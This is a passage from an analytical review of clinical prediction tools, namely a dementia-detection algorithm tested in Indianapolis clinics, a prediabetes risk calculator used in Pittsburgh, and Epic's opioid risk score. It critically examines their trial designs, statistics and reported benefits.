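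Future Health Today used gentler prompts. Claridge and colleagues report that clinicians who tried an early version described them as subtle and not disruptive. Practices in the later trial could use the tool as they chose, and follow-up did not clearly improve. The trial did not test whether more intrusive prompts would have worked better.

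## A machine-learning flag for undiagnosed dementia in Indianapolis

The Passive Digital Marker is a machine-learning model that searches older patients' health records for signs of undiagnosed dementia. Researchers at Indiana University and the Regenstrief Institute, a health-research organisation in Indianapolis, developed it for primary care. They tested it in nine of the city's clinics in a cluster randomised trial called Digital Detection of Dementia. Clinics that combined the algorithm with a short patient questionnaire recorded more new diagnoses than clinics giving usual care, but clinics that used the algorithm alone did not.

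More than half of older people with dementia in primary care never get a formal and timely diagnosis, according to the main paper on the trial, *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025). Malaz Boustani, the geriatrician who leads the work, told Borfitz that one reason is that doctors record structured data "below the neck" and leave any clues about memory and mood in their free-text notes (*Pragmatic Trials Testing 'Passive Digital Marker' For Detecting Dementia*, 2023). The Indianapolis algorithm reads these notes, which the British cancer tools could not use because they relied on codes.

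### What the algorithm reads

Ben Miled, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Dementia With Routine Care EMR Data*, built the model from the records of an Indiana health-data network. They compared 2,159 patients who had received a first dementia diagnosis with 11,558 who had not, matched by birth year, sex, race and date. The model used up to ten years of each patient's record, excluding the final year before diagnosis. A second version excluded the final three years.

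The model has 235 inputs. A hundred count prescriptions from different groups of drugs, and 19 count diagnoses that experts linked to dementia, such as stroke and depression. Another 110 count groups of words in the notes. The rest are age, sex, race and three fields for the institution that supplied the data.

The team chose words by comparing how often each one appeared per patient in the groups with and without dementia. "Abdomen" qualified because it appeared 7.9 times per patient with dementia and 5.7 times per patient without it. The team also kept 43 misspellings of "abdomen" so that nobody would have to correct future notes. The most useful word groups included "independently", which makes some sense for dementia, and "accurate", which is harder to explain to a doctor.

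The published model is a random forest of 500 decision trees. The team also tried a neural network, but it was less accurate. Borfitz's article nevertheless describes the marker as a neural network. The trial paper calls the marker only a machine-learning algorithm and cites the 2020 study for its accuracy.

The one-year model had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 77% on patients left out of training. The team usually quotes an accuracy of 80%, which matches the result for patients whose records came from a single institution. The trial paper reports an accuracy of 85%, a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%. These three figures cannot all be right, because accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity.

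A more serious problem is that a patient's institution was one of the strongest predictors. Without it, the one-year model's accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Ben Miled and colleagues suggest that the institution may indicate how complete a patient's records are. But the patients with dementia came from 15 institutions and the others from 25, so at least ten institutions supplied only patients without dementia. The model could have gained accuracy by learning which institutions those were. That would help little in the trial, because all nine clinics belonged to one health system.

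Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, and the drug company Eisai later tested the marker on Geisinger's past records, according to The Moultrie Observer's *Study shows effectiveness of AI tools in predicting dementia*. Boustani told Borfitz that the marker did about as well there as in Indiana, or slightly better.

### How the flag and the questionnaire worked

The clinics belong to Eskenazi Health, which serves mainly low-income patients. When staff registered a patient for a visit, the record system looked up the patient's latest score. If it was above 59%, the clinician received a message listing the main reasons for the score and recommending referral to Eskenazi's memory clinic. *Digital Detection of Dementia (D Cubed) Trials* (Boustani and Fowler, 2024) reports that in the first year the result appeared only as an alert that did not interrupt the clinician. The team added an inbox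 message in the second year because the alert was easy to miss. Use was also poor at launch, so the team retrained staff and changed the display.

In the clinics that used both tools, the system also invited patients to complete the Quick Dementia Rating System through an online patient portal. The form takes under three minutes and has ten questions, which cover memory, orientation, decision-making, activities outside the home, activities at home, personal hygiene, behaviour, language, mood and attention. Each answer scores from 0 for no problem to 3 for a severe one, and a total above 1.5 counted as positive in the trial.

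Galvin, Tolea and Chrisphonte (2020), in *Using a patient-reported outcome to improve detection of cognitive impairment and dementia*, tested the form on 261 patients at a specialist centre in Florida. It distinguished well between people with and without any impairment (c-statistic 0.885). However, 96.5% of these patients were white and most were already impaired, whereas 55% of the trial's patients were Black and none had a diagnosis. The Florida patients also rated their problems as milder than their caregivers did, and the gap was widest in severe dementia. A form that relies on self-report may therefore miss some of the people who most need help.

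### More diagnoses, but only with both tools

The researchers randomly assigned three clinics to usual care, three to the algorithm alone and three to the algorithm plus the form. They analysed 5,325 patients aged 65 or over who had no diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment at the start. Mild cognitive impairment is a decline in memory or thinking that leaves a person largely independent, and it does not always lead to dementia.

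| | Usual care | Algorithm alone | Algorithm plus form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| New diagnosis within 12 months | 213 (12.4%) | 134 (10.3%) | 355 (15.4%) |
| Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | – | 0.84 (0.63–1.11) | 1.31 (1.05–1.64) |
| Any diagnostic assessment | 500 (29.0%) | 362 (27.8%) | 844 (36.7%) |
| Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | – | 0.94 (0.72–1.22) | 1.41 (1.12–1.77) |

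The trial's headline figures, 31% more diagnoses and 41% more assessments, are increases in odds. The odds are the number of patients with a diagnosis divided by the number without one, and they rise faster than the rate when an outcome is fairly common. Compared with usual care, the diagnosis rate was about 25% higher, or three extra diagnoses per 100 patients, and the assessment rate was about 26% higher, or eight extra assessments per 100.

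Both outcomes are broader than they sound. A "diagnosis" could be a code for mild cognitive impairment, although the developers had excluded patients with that condition when training the algorithm. An "assessment" could be a brain scan or a memory test, but also a thyroid or vitamin B12 test, which doctors often order for other reasons.

Kleiman, Plewes and colleagues (2022) predicted in the trial's protocol, *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*, that the two tools together would raise the yearly diagnosis rate from 6% to 13%. The usual-care clinics reached 12.4% with neither tool. Their rate may have been this high partly because it included mild cognitive impairment.

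### What the algorithm contributed

Boustani and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm alone was not effective. The lower diagnosis rate in those clinics does not show harm, because the confidence interval includes no effect. A separate analysis of time to diagnosis slightly favored the algorithm, with a hazard ratio of 1.14 (0.88 to 1.49). A modest benefit is possible, but the trial provides no good evidence of one.

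The published counts suggest that the form is unlikely to account for the whole improvement, although the trial had no clinics using the form alone and so could not test this directly. Only 476 of the 2,301 patients in the combined clinics (20.7%) completed the form. The other 1,825 received 290 of the 355 diagnoses, which leaves 65 among those who completed it. At the usual-care rate, the combined clinics would have made about 284 diagnoses, 71 fewer than they did. Even if the form had led to all 65 diagnoses among the patients who completed it, their answers could not explain the full increase.

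Boustani and colleagues suggest that having the form made clinicians trust the algorithm more. The invitation may also have prompted patients to mention memory problems without filling anything in. Or the three combined clinics may already have been diagnosing more patients than the others. Diagnosis rates from before the trial would help settle this, but the paper does not give them.

The algorithm identified patients with a higher chance of diagnosis. It flagged 663 (36%) of the 1,825 patients without a completed form. Clinicians diagnosed 24.0% of the flagged patients within a year, compared with 11.3% of the unflagged. The difference may be partly due to clinicians acting on the flags, but flagged patients were also more likely to receive a diagnosis in the clinics where nobody saw the result.

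The model's performance was still well below the development figures. It flagged 55% of the patients who later received a diagnosis and 33% of those who did not, a specificity of 67%. Later diagnosis is an imperfect standard, since many patients without one may have been impaired.

As with PRISM in Wales, a somewhat informative score did not necessarily change care. Of the 663 flagged patients, 58% had no diagnostic assessment on record, even by the trial's broad definition.

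### How much nine clinics can show

The trial had thousands of patients but randomised only nine clinics, which had between 27 and 1,131 patients each. One enthusiastic doctor or a vacant post could noticeably change the result for a whole arm. The three algorithm-only clinics had 27, 461 and 812 patients, so that arm's result depends almost entirely on two clinics.

Six clinics can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if the tools had no effect, chance alone would give all three combined clinics higher diagnosis rates than all three usual-care clinics, or all three lower rates, one time in ten.

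The published confidence interval is narrower than this suggests because, in the statistical model, patients at the same clinic were hardly more alike than patients at different clinics. The intracluster correlation, the ICC in the design-effect formula for the ERICA cancer trial, was estimated to be below 0.01. But even a tiny correlation matters when clinics are this large, and the six combined and usual-care clinics had an average of 671 patients each. Nine clinics are too few to tell an ICC of 0.002 from zero, yet by a rough calculation, an ICC of 0.002 would more than double the variance, and the confidence interval for the increase in diagnoses would then include no effect.

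Boustani and colleagues also compared average rates by clinic, and again found more diagnoses in the combined arm. The size of the difference is less certain. *Digital Detection of Dementia (D Cubed) Trials*, a conference abstract on the same 5,325 patients (Boustani, 2025), reports adjusted odds ratios for diagnosis of 1.44 with both tools and 1.06 with the algorithm alone, compared with 1.31 and 0.84 in the paper. The unadjusted figures differ too, so the team probably changed more than the adjustment for patients' characteristics.

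### Were the extra diagnoses correct?

Researchers can check a prediction of future disease against what later happens to the patient, but a flag for undiagnosed dementia is harder to check because a missed case stays hidden until somebody examines the patient. The trial counted codes in the record and did not independently examine patients to see whether the codes were right.

Undiagnosed cognitive impairment seems to be very common at these clinics. *Prevalence of Unrecognized Cognitive Impairment in Federally Qualified Health Centers* (Kulshreshtha, Parker and colleagues, 2024) reports full assessments of 204 older patients at five Eskenazi centres who had no diagnosis. Of these, 12.3% had dementia and 62.3% had mild cognitive impairment. These rates may be too high for the clinics as a whole, because the researchers approached 844 people and those worried about their memory may have been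 more willing to take part.

If the rates are even roughly right, most of the patients who received the extra diagnoses probably had some impairment. But this is weak evidence that the algorithm helped, because a doctor who picked patients from that sample at random would have found impairment three times out of four. The rates also suggest that even the combined clinics missed most of the impairment among their patients. Distinguishing dementia from milder impairment is harder, and the paper does not report the two separately.

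*An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* reports that when codes or dementia drugs in the record indicated impairment, a review of the patient's notes usually confirmed it. This is only partly reassuring about the accuracy of codes, because such a review mostly checks one part of the record against another. The Indianapolis team has since compared a newer version of the marker with specialists' diagnoses. In Boustani, Prince and colleagues (2025), *Passive digital markers (PDMs) for Early Detection of ADRD*, it had a c-statistic of 0.75 for predicting dementia a year ahead. The test used 204 patients whose characteristics match those in the Kulshreshtha study, where only 25 people had dementia.

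The number of diagnoses is therefore a weak measure of success. It rises whether the new diagnoses are right or wrong, and clinicians who have just seen a patient flagged as at risk may be more likely to enter a diagnosis code. Under the protocol, the doctors doing the diagnostic work-up would not know which trial arm a patient was in, but the primary care clinicians knew. In a stronger test, specialists who had not seen the flags would examine a random sample of patients from every arm.

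### Benefits to patients and the cost of false flags

A correct diagnosis can help patients and their families plan, manage medicines and guard against financial scams. Drugs now exist for early Alzheimer's disease. Eskenazi also gives patients with dementia a care coordinator, which many American clinics do not, so its patients may have more to gain from a diagnosis than patients elsewhere. But the trial did not measure whether patients were healthier, safer or less distressed. Boustani and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older people for cognitive impairment.

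The number of false flags depends on how common undiagnosed dementia is. The calculation below uses the sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80% quoted in the trial paper. The lower prevalence is based on an estimate Boustani gave Borfitz, that 6% of primary care patients have dementia and 2% have a diagnosis.

| Patients with undiagnosed dementia, per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Flagged without dementia | PPV |
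|---|---|---|---|
| 123, as in the Eskenazi sample | 93 | 175 | 35% |
| 40, by Boustani's estimate | 30 | 192 | 14% |

Some of the people flagged who do not have dementia would have mild cognitive impairment, so their flags would not be entirely false alarms. Others would go through a worrying conversation, and perhaps blood tests and a brain scan, unnecessarily. The trial paper does not estimate these harms.

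Kleiman and colleagues expected no harm except a possible loss of confidentiality. They cited an earlier Indiana trial in which screening had no negative effect on depression, anxiety or quality of life. In that trial a research assistant gave patients a short memory test, whereas a patient flagged by software may first hear of the concern at a visit about something else. Kleiman and colleagues also report that up to 38% of primary care patients refuse memory tests. The algorithm avoids this obstacle because it doesn't need patients' cooperation, but this means it also scores people who would have refused.

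### "Zero clinician time"

Regenstrief Institute's *Zero-cost, AI-driven digital detection identifies Alzheimer's and related dementias* (2025) quotes Boustani saying that the marker "is zero cost and requires no clinician time". The trial paper also concludes that the combined approach took no extra time, labour or effort from the clinical team, but it reports no measurements of clinicians' time.

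The claim is fair only for calculating the score, which doesn't require anyone to give a test or type in data. A clinician still has to read the message, decide whether it makes sense, raise the subject with the patient and arrange a referral, while avoiding the alert fatigue that the protocol listed as a risk. Boustani told Borfitz in 2023 that the marker has no value without that follow-up, and that doctors would have to change their behaviour to provide it.

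In the press release he says that most other methods of early detection need at least five minutes of a doctor's time. If discussing a flag also took five minutes, the 663 flagged patients who did not complete the form would need about 55 hours of doctors' time. The combined clinics also carried out about 177 more assessments than they would have at the usual-care rate. Some were only blood tests, but a full assessment at the memory clinic includes an interview with someone who knows the patient, a neurological examination, memory tests and a brain scan.

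"Zero cost" means there is no licence fee, because the algorithm is open source. A health system still needs people to install it and, as the poor uptake at launch showed, to train staff. Boustani also co-founded DigiCARE Realized, a start-up that was working on a commercial version of the marker in 2023.

*Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High-Risk Patients in Primary Care* (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary results from a trial of another dementia algorithm, eRADAR, at Kaiser Permanente Washington and the University of California, San Francisco. As follow-up, patients with scores in roughly the top 15% could be invited to a "brain health" visit with a member of the research team. About 30% of those contacted completed a visit, and attendance was much lower among older, Black and Asian patients. About half of those who attended had possible dementia or mild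 cognitive impairment.

*Closing the gap in recognizing cognitive impairment* (Lozano, 2026) reports that Kaiser Permanente Washington plans to build eRADAR into its record system. The article quotes one of the tool's developers as saying that half the people with scores in the top 15% had impairment. The trial found this only among the minority who attended, who may differ from those who didn't.

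### The missing Florida results

The researchers planned a second trial with the same design at University of Miami clinics, where they expected many more Hispanic patients. Boustani compared this to US drug approval, which relies on repeating a result. The Florida trial was due to begin in early 2023, but Tundra Space's *Digital Detection of Dementia (D Cubed) Studies*, a copy of its registry entry, gives a start date of November 2023 and a target of 3,150 patients. In October 2025, two weeks before the trial's planned completion date, the entry still listed it as recruiting. No results appear to have been published by December 2026.

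Another Indiana study, listed on Syfrah, texts flagged patients before their next appointment to invite them to a cognitive assessment. Its outcomes include the share of patients who book one.

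## A diabetes risk calculator that shows the benefit of treatment

People with prediabetes have blood sugar that is above normal but below the level for diabetes. More than a third of American adults have it, and their chances of developing diabetes vary widely. A calculator from Tufts Medical Center in Boston and the American Medical Group Association (AMGA) estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within three years. It also estimates what the risk would be if the patient completed an intensive lifestyle programme or took metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar. PRISM, by contrast, gave Welsh practices a score with no prescribed action.

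Patients at a medical group near Pittsburgh that introduced the calculator developed diabetes less often than similar patients elsewhere. The comparison was not randomised, and the calculator may account for only a small part of the difference.

### Joining patient records to a trial

Ordinary health records show how often people develop diabetes, but they are a poor guide to the effect of treatment because doctors choose whom to treat. *Referral to the NHS Diabetes Prevention Programme and conversion from nondiabetic hyperglycaemia* found that people in England who were prescribed metformin were more likely to develop diabetes. The difference arose because doctors gave the drug to the patients at highest risk. This is an example of confounding, where the treated and untreated groups also differ in something else that affects the outcome. A randomised trial avoids this problem, but the people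 who join trials are often unlike those in an ordinary clinic.

In *An Electronic Health Record–Compatible Model to Predict Personalized Treatment Effects*, Kent, Nelson and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated the risk from health records and the treatment effects from a trial. The records covered 2.15 million Americans with prediabetes. The researchers fitted a Cox regression, the type of model used in QRISK, to data from half of these people and tested it on the other half, who lived in the Midwest.

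The model has 11 inputs: age, sex, race, smoking, body mass index, a diagnosis of high blood pressure, systolic blood pressure, HDL cholesterol, triglycerides (a blood fat), fasting glucose and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months). The team left out family history, waist size and physical activity because records seldom capture them well. In the Midwest the c-statistic was 0.76. Among the quarter of patients at highest risk, the model predicted that 19.2% would develop diabetes, and 19.6% did. In the lowest-risk quarter, it predicted 3.1%, and the observed rate was 1.8%.

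More than half the patients had no HbA1c result. When a value is missing, the calculator inserts the median and then applies a correction learned from other patients missing the same value. A missing HbA1c multiplies the hazard by 0.75, perhaps because doctors order the test for patients they are worried about. The correction assumes that values are missing for the same reasons as they were for those earlier patients, so it would become less reliable at a clinic that began testing everybody.

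The treatment effects come from 3,081 participants in the Diabetes Prevention Program, a trial that compared metformin, a placebo and a lifestyle programme. The lifestyle group had 16 lessons with a case manager and aimed to lose 7% of their weight and exercise for 150 minutes a week. Kent and colleagues refitted their 11-input model to these participants, because the trial measured things differently and enrolled people at higher risk. They then checked whether each treatment worked equally well at every level of risk.

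The lifestyle programme had a hazard ratio of 0.43 at every level of risk. Metformin had no apparent benefit in the lowest-risk quarter (1.1, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 2.0) but worked about as well as the lifestyle programme in the highest (0.45). This gradient is less certain than it looks, because when the team applied the original equation to the trial without refitting it, the pattern was similar but the p-value rose from 0.003 to 0.08. *External validation and application of a machine learning–based model for diabetes progression* also found that metformin helped mainly people at high risk, but it used the same trial, so it is not independent confirmation.

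The calculator gives two patients with the same overall risk the same estimated benefit, even if they differ in other ways. *Development and Validation of a Diabetes Risk Prediction Model* describes a model in which the effect of treatment depends on individual characteristics. This model predicted that the lifestyle programme would be best for 86% of the trial's participants and metformin for the rest. The expected benefit of metformin was greater for heavier people.

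### Two patients, same programme, different benefit

Patient A's results are from a screenshot of the calculator that Kent and colleagues published. Patient B's are from a poster by Ciemins, Cuddeback and colleagues, *Using a Predictive Model for People with Prediabetes*. The last four rows can be calculated from the first three.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year risk with usual care | 31.9% | 17.1% |
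| Risk with the lifestyle programme | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Risk with metformin | 21.4% | 13.2% |
| Reduction with the lifestyle programme | 18.5 points | 9.9 points |
| Reduction with metformin | 10.5 points | 3.9 points |
| Patients treated per case prevented, lifestyle | 5 | 10 |
| Patients treated per case prevented, metformin | 10 | 26 |

The lifestyle programme lowers both patients' risk by 58%. Patient A's risk falls from 31.9% to 13.4%, so the programme would prevent 18 or 19 cases of diabetes among 100 people like A. Among 100 people like B, only 17 would develop diabetes without treatment, and the programme would prevent about ten of those cases. The proportional gap in benefit is wider with metformin, because its relative risk reduction is also smaller for B (23%) than for A (33%).

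Telling both patients that the programme cuts risk by 58% would hide this difference. The difference also matters to a clinic with few places. Kent and colleagues estimate that treating only the quarter of patients at highest risk would achieve 53% of the benefit of giving everyone the lifestyle programme, and 73% of the benefit of giving everyone metformin.

These estimates assume that patients follow the treatment as well as the trial's participants did. Kent and colleagues argue that such estimates are right for someone deciding whether to make the effort, but they are a poor guide to what a referral achieves. Of the first 487 patients the Pittsburgh clinics referred to the programme, 64 enrolled. If those 64 had benefited as much as trial participants and the others not at all, doctors would have needed to refer about 41 people like patient A to prevent one case.

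The calculator also covers only three years. *The cost-effectiveness of diabetes prevention* (Herman, 2015) reports that over ten years the reduction in diabetes fell from 58% to 34% for the lifestyle programme and from 31% to 18% for metformin, although by then the researchers had offered lifestyle sessions to all three groups. The calculator omits tirzepatide, a newer and expensive weight-loss drug that lowered the hazard of diabetes by 93% in a trial of people with prediabetes and obesity.

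### How the Pittsburgh clinics used it

*Effect of Using Personalized Estimates of Diabetes Risk During Primary Care Visits* (Olchanski, Skiro and colleagues, *Learning Health Systems*, 2026) describes how Premier Medical Associates introduced the calculator at its seven primary care offices in May 2018. Every Sunday the record system listed the patients with prediabetes who had appointments that week. A nurse ran the calculator the day before each visit and told the clinician the result at the morning team meeting. All clinical staff had training on prediabetes and how to discuss the figures. Premier also added a way to refer patients to the lifestyle programme from within the record, and circulated quarterly reports on how many patients had a score and what treatment they got.

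Staff had calculated a risk for 52% of eligible patients after nine months and 82% after 20 months. A second health system, Mercy, installed the calculator early in the pandemic but withdrew from the project when further waves of covid strained its staff.

Before the launch, Premier had never formally referred a patient with prediabetes to the programme at the local YMCA, and fewer than 5% of these patients had a metformin prescription. Afterwards, 74% of high-risk patients received a referral or a prescription, compared with 19% of those at intermediate risk and 8% of those at low risk. About seven in ten of the treated high-risk patients got a referral, and the rest got metformin. Clinicians were clearly paying attention to the score. However, a referral counted as treatment even if the patient never went.

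The 2026 paper describes the high-risk group as the top quarter of scores. But *Role of personalized predictions for people with prediabetes* (Olchanski, Ciemins and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis that ran to December 2020, put half of all scored patients in that group. This may be because the cut-off came from national data and Premier's patients scored higher than the national average.

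Clinicians liked the calculator, and the share who felt confident about estimating a patient's risk rose from 10 of 24 before the launch to 26 of 28 after it. The training they had just received may have contributed to this rise, and their confidence doesn't show that their estimates were accurate. Patients' confidence in understanding their own risk barely changed, from 63.8% to 66.9%. *Clinician perceptions of a clinical decision support system to reduce cardiovascular risk* reports a survey about a different tool for patients with prediabetes, and found no significant differences between clinicians who had access to that tool and those who didn't.

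### Fewer cases than in matched patients

To see whether fewer people developed diabetes, Olchanski and colleagues compared Premier patients insured by Highmark, a local insurer, with similar Highmark patients at other practices in the same health network. Those practices used a different record system and did not have the calculator. The team paired patients from the two groups who had similar propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability, based on a patient's characteristics, of being in the group with the calculator. The 15 characteristics included age, sex, body mass index, earlier visits and the calculator's own prediction of diabetes risk.

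This produced 221 pairs. Within three years, 43 of the Premier patients (19.5%) developed diabetes, compared with 61 of the others (27.6%), a difference of 8.1 percentage points (p = 0.042). A simple calculation that ignores the pairing gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 16 percentage points. By the same calculation, one more case at Premier would have raised the p-value above 0.05.

The difference is also larger than the treatments can easily explain. Suppose that 74% of the Premier patients received a referral or a prescription, that 13% of those referred enrolled, and that everyone who enrolled or had metformin did as well as patient A would in the trial. Suppose too that the matched patients received neither treatment. Diabetes would then fall by about 11%, or three percentage points, which would leave the other five points unexplained. Olchanski and colleagues suggest that talking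 about risk may in itself have prompted patients to look after themselves better.

The matched patients also show that the calculator overestimated risk. It predicted an average risk of 35% for them, but 27.6% developed diabetes. The team has since recalibrated it. Overestimating the risk also makes the benefit of treatment look larger than it is. If patient A's true risk were lower by the same proportion, it would be about 25%, and the lifestyle programme would reduce it by 15 percentage points instead of 18.5.

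### What matching can and cannot rule out

After matching, the Premier patients were no younger or thinner than the others and had the same predicted risk, so these factors are unlikely to explain the result. The groups were less well matched on income, with 19% of the Premier patients living in low-income areas compared with 29% of the others. That difference was larger than the team's own limit for a negligible one, and poverty can make it harder to eat well and exercise.

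Patients who were already keen on prevention are a harder problem, because they would probably have done better with or without a calculator. The team tried to account for this by matching patients on Highmark's estimate of how receptive each would be to joining a health programme, and the groups' averages were almost equal. But the estimate is an insurer's prediction and may not distinguish a patient who has just resolved to lose weight from one who has not.

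How much this matters depends on who counted as a Premier patient. The published paper defined them as people whose care team had access to the calculator, whether or not anyone discussed the result, so keen patients had little opportunity to select themselves. The abstract of a preprint, *Effect of discussing personalized estimates of diabetes risk for people with prediabetes*, instead described people who had discussed their risk with a clinician, and keen patients could well be overrepresented in that group.

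The matching did not account for differences between clinicians. Olchanski and colleagues say that Premier had a strong champion for the project and a long habit of sharing data to improve care, so its doctors may have been better at prevention before they had the calculator. Because all the patients with the tool came from Premier and none of the others did, matching patients cannot separate the effect of the calculator from the effect of being treated at Premier. A comparison of diabetes rates at the same practices before 2018 would give some idea of how much Premier already differed.

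The two groups also qualified for the study differently. Premier patients had an HbA1c result in the prediabetes range from the previous year, while the other patients' result could be two years old. Some of the other patients may have moved closer to diabetes, or developed it, since that test. Ciemins and colleagues report that Premier diagnosed diabetes in 118 people over 19 months, partly because clinicians were screening more. Anyone diagnosed before the study visit would have been ineligible, which would leave a healthier group at Premier. More testing after that visit would make the Premier group look less healthy, because it would reveal cases that other practices missed.

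Even if Premier's project did prevent diabetes, its staff training, weekly list and easier referrals might have achieved much the same without the calculator. Olchanski and colleagues acknowledge this and say that practice-level differences may have confounded the result. The publicity was less careful. AMGA's *Stopping Diabetes Before It Starts* calls the personal risk estimate "a simple, scalable change", and the headline of McNulty (2026), *EHR-based risk calculator reduces 3-year diabetes risk in patients with prediabetes*, states cause and effect, although the article itself mentions the limitations.

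### What randomised trials have found

No randomised trial of this calculator appears to have been published by December 2026, but trials of similar tools give reasons for caution. In *Impact of applying a diabetes risk score in primary care*, Seidel-Jacobs, Kohl and colleagues (2022) randomised German doctors to add a diabetes risk score to a routine health check or to do the check as usual. A year later, the 153 patients in the risk-score group reported more physical activity than the 162 others, equivalent to nearly two hours' walking a week, but the confidence interval ran from about an hour less to five hours more. Weight hardly differed between the groups. The researchers concluded that a score alone is not effective, though a trial this small could have missed a useful change.

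The PRIDE trial in California tested the effect of showing patients the benefit of treatment. *The Effectiveness of Shared Decision-making for Diabetes Prevention* (Duru, Mangione and colleagues, 2023) reports its longer-term results. Pharmacists at the intervention practices went through a decision aid with each patient and then arranged whatever treatment the patient chose. According to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Diabetes Prevention Outcomes*, the aid gave average risks with lifestyle change, with metformin and with neither, so patients did not see a personal estimate.

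Within four months, 23% of the intervention patients in PRIDE had enrolled in a lifestyle programme and 19% had started metformin, compared with 0.4% and 1.6% of the control patients. After three years, the intervention patients had lost 2.7 pounds more than the controls, but 15% had developed diabetes, compared with 14% of the controls. A rough calculation that ignores clustering suggests that the true relative reduction in diabetes could be as large as about 20%, which is less than the 30% at Premier.

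PRIDE was also only partly randomised. The researchers randomised 20 practices, but patients at the intervention practices had to volunteer, and the researchers then used propensity scores to choose similar controls. Keen volunteers should have made the decision aid look more effective than it was, which makes the lack of any difference in diabetes more convincing.

### What a trial of the calculator would add

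Randomisation would balance the groups, apart from chance differences, on patients' keenness, clinicians' ability and factors nobody had thought to measure. Olchanski and colleagues say the ideal would be to randomise patients within the same practices, but point out that using the calculator for some patients could also change how doctors treat the control patients. Randomising whole practices, as in the ERICA cancer trial, reduces that risk but needs more patients.

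To isolate the calculator's effect, a trial would need to give every practice the same training, weekly list and referral system, but show the scores to only some of them. A third group could see the risk without the benefit of treatment. This would test whether showing the benefit changes what patients do, which the Pittsburgh evaluation could not.

The researchers would also need to give everyone an HbA1c test at the end. *Community health worker intervention to prevent incident type 2 diabetes* (Schwartz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relied on diagnosis codes to identify diabetes in a New York trial of health workers who coached people with prediabetes. Diabetes was recorded in 5.9% of the coached patients and 4.3% of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 78% of the coached patients saw a primary care clinician during the trial, compared with 63% of the controls,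 so they had more opportunities to get a diagnosis.

A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 430 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one at Premier. It would need about 3,400 in each group to detect the three-point fall that the treatments might plausibly have produced. Premier saw only about 2,500 patients with prediabetes in 20 months, so the larger trial would have to involve several medical groups.

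## Epic's opioid risk score: testing a vendor's model on local patients

The Pittsburgh medical group got its diabetes calculator from the researchers who built and tested it. A clinic can also get a risk model from the company that supplies its record software, sometimes before anyone outside the company has published a test of it. Epic, one such company, introduced an Opioid Risk Score in 2019. It estimates the chance that a primary care patient will overdose on opioids within 12 months or be diagnosed with opioid use disorder, which is addiction to drugs such as oxycodone, heroin or fentanyl.

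The first independent evaluation came out in February 2026. At three American health systems, the score ranked patients by risk well, but it flagged only 185 of the 2,362 who later had the outcome.

### How a model comes with the software

A supplier's model runs inside software that clinicians already use, so it avoids the integration problems that keep many tools out of consultations. According to Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025), the health system connects the model's inputs to its own data, and Epic oversees the configuration. The health system can then run Epic's validation tools on its own patients before launch, and monitoring tools afterwards. Epic reviews the models it has developed every three or six months to decide which to improve or withdraw.

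Buyers of Epic's score can see documentation inside the system, explanations of the factors behind a score, and the background information that federal transparency rules require. But the model is proprietary, whereas ClinRisk publishes the source code of QRISK3, so anyone can check a patient's QRISK3 score by hand. Buyers therefore have to judge Epic's model mainly by comparing its scores with what later happens to patients.

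Epic made this comparison easier in May 2024 by releasing a free, open-source validation tool, according to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024). Epic's *Getting Started* explains that the user supplies a table of timed scores and a table of patient outcomes. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* reports concern about a conflict of interest, since Epic sells models that the tool would test. Corey Miller, an Epic vice president, replied that the tool works with any company's models. Anyone can inspect the code, which makes deliberate bias unlikely. A more practical problem is that someone at the health system has to run the test, and Epic presents local validation as something its tools allow rather than as a condition of launch.

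The Opioid Risk Score uses a machine-learning method called cognitive computing and was trained on data from 2015 to 2018, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*. Nicole Fitzgerald, who studies drug trends at Columbia University, told Filter that which opioids people take and how they take them have changed dramatically in recent years. Stephanie Hooker, who led the evaluation, said that health records contain little about patients' social circumstances, which may predict addiction better than the data clinics routinely collect.

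### What the validation found

*External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026) studied 704,764 patients aged 18 to 75 who had visited a primary care clinic between April 2021 and December 2022 and had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder. The patients came from 92 clinics in Pennsylvania, in Minneapolis and along the border between Minnesota and North Dakota. The researchers took the first score that the record system calculated for each eligible patient in that period and checked whether the patient was diagnosed with the disorder or had an overdose in the next 12 months.

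Anson's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* gives the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, and the rest of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Diagnosis or overdose within 12 months | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,922 | 702,099 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,402 | 704,764 |

(The study's abstract gives 699,926 for the patients correctly left unflagged, which would make the total four too high.)

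The score flagged 185 of the 2,362 patients who had the outcome, a sensitivity of 7.8%. Of the 2,665 patients it flagged, 185 had the outcome, a PPV of 6.9%. In an average clinic, it would have flagged about 29 patients, two of whom had the outcome, and missed another 24 who had it.

A PPV of 6.9% is reasonable for such a rare outcome. It is about 21 times the average risk of 0.34% and well above the 2% risk at which the English cancer alerts appear. The low sensitivity is a bigger problem. Patients without a flag had a risk of 0.31%, barely below average, so a clinician learns almost nothing when a patient isn't flagged.

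Overall accuracy does not show this. The score classified 99.3% of patients correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would have classified 99.7% correctly.

### Why a good c-statistic did not help

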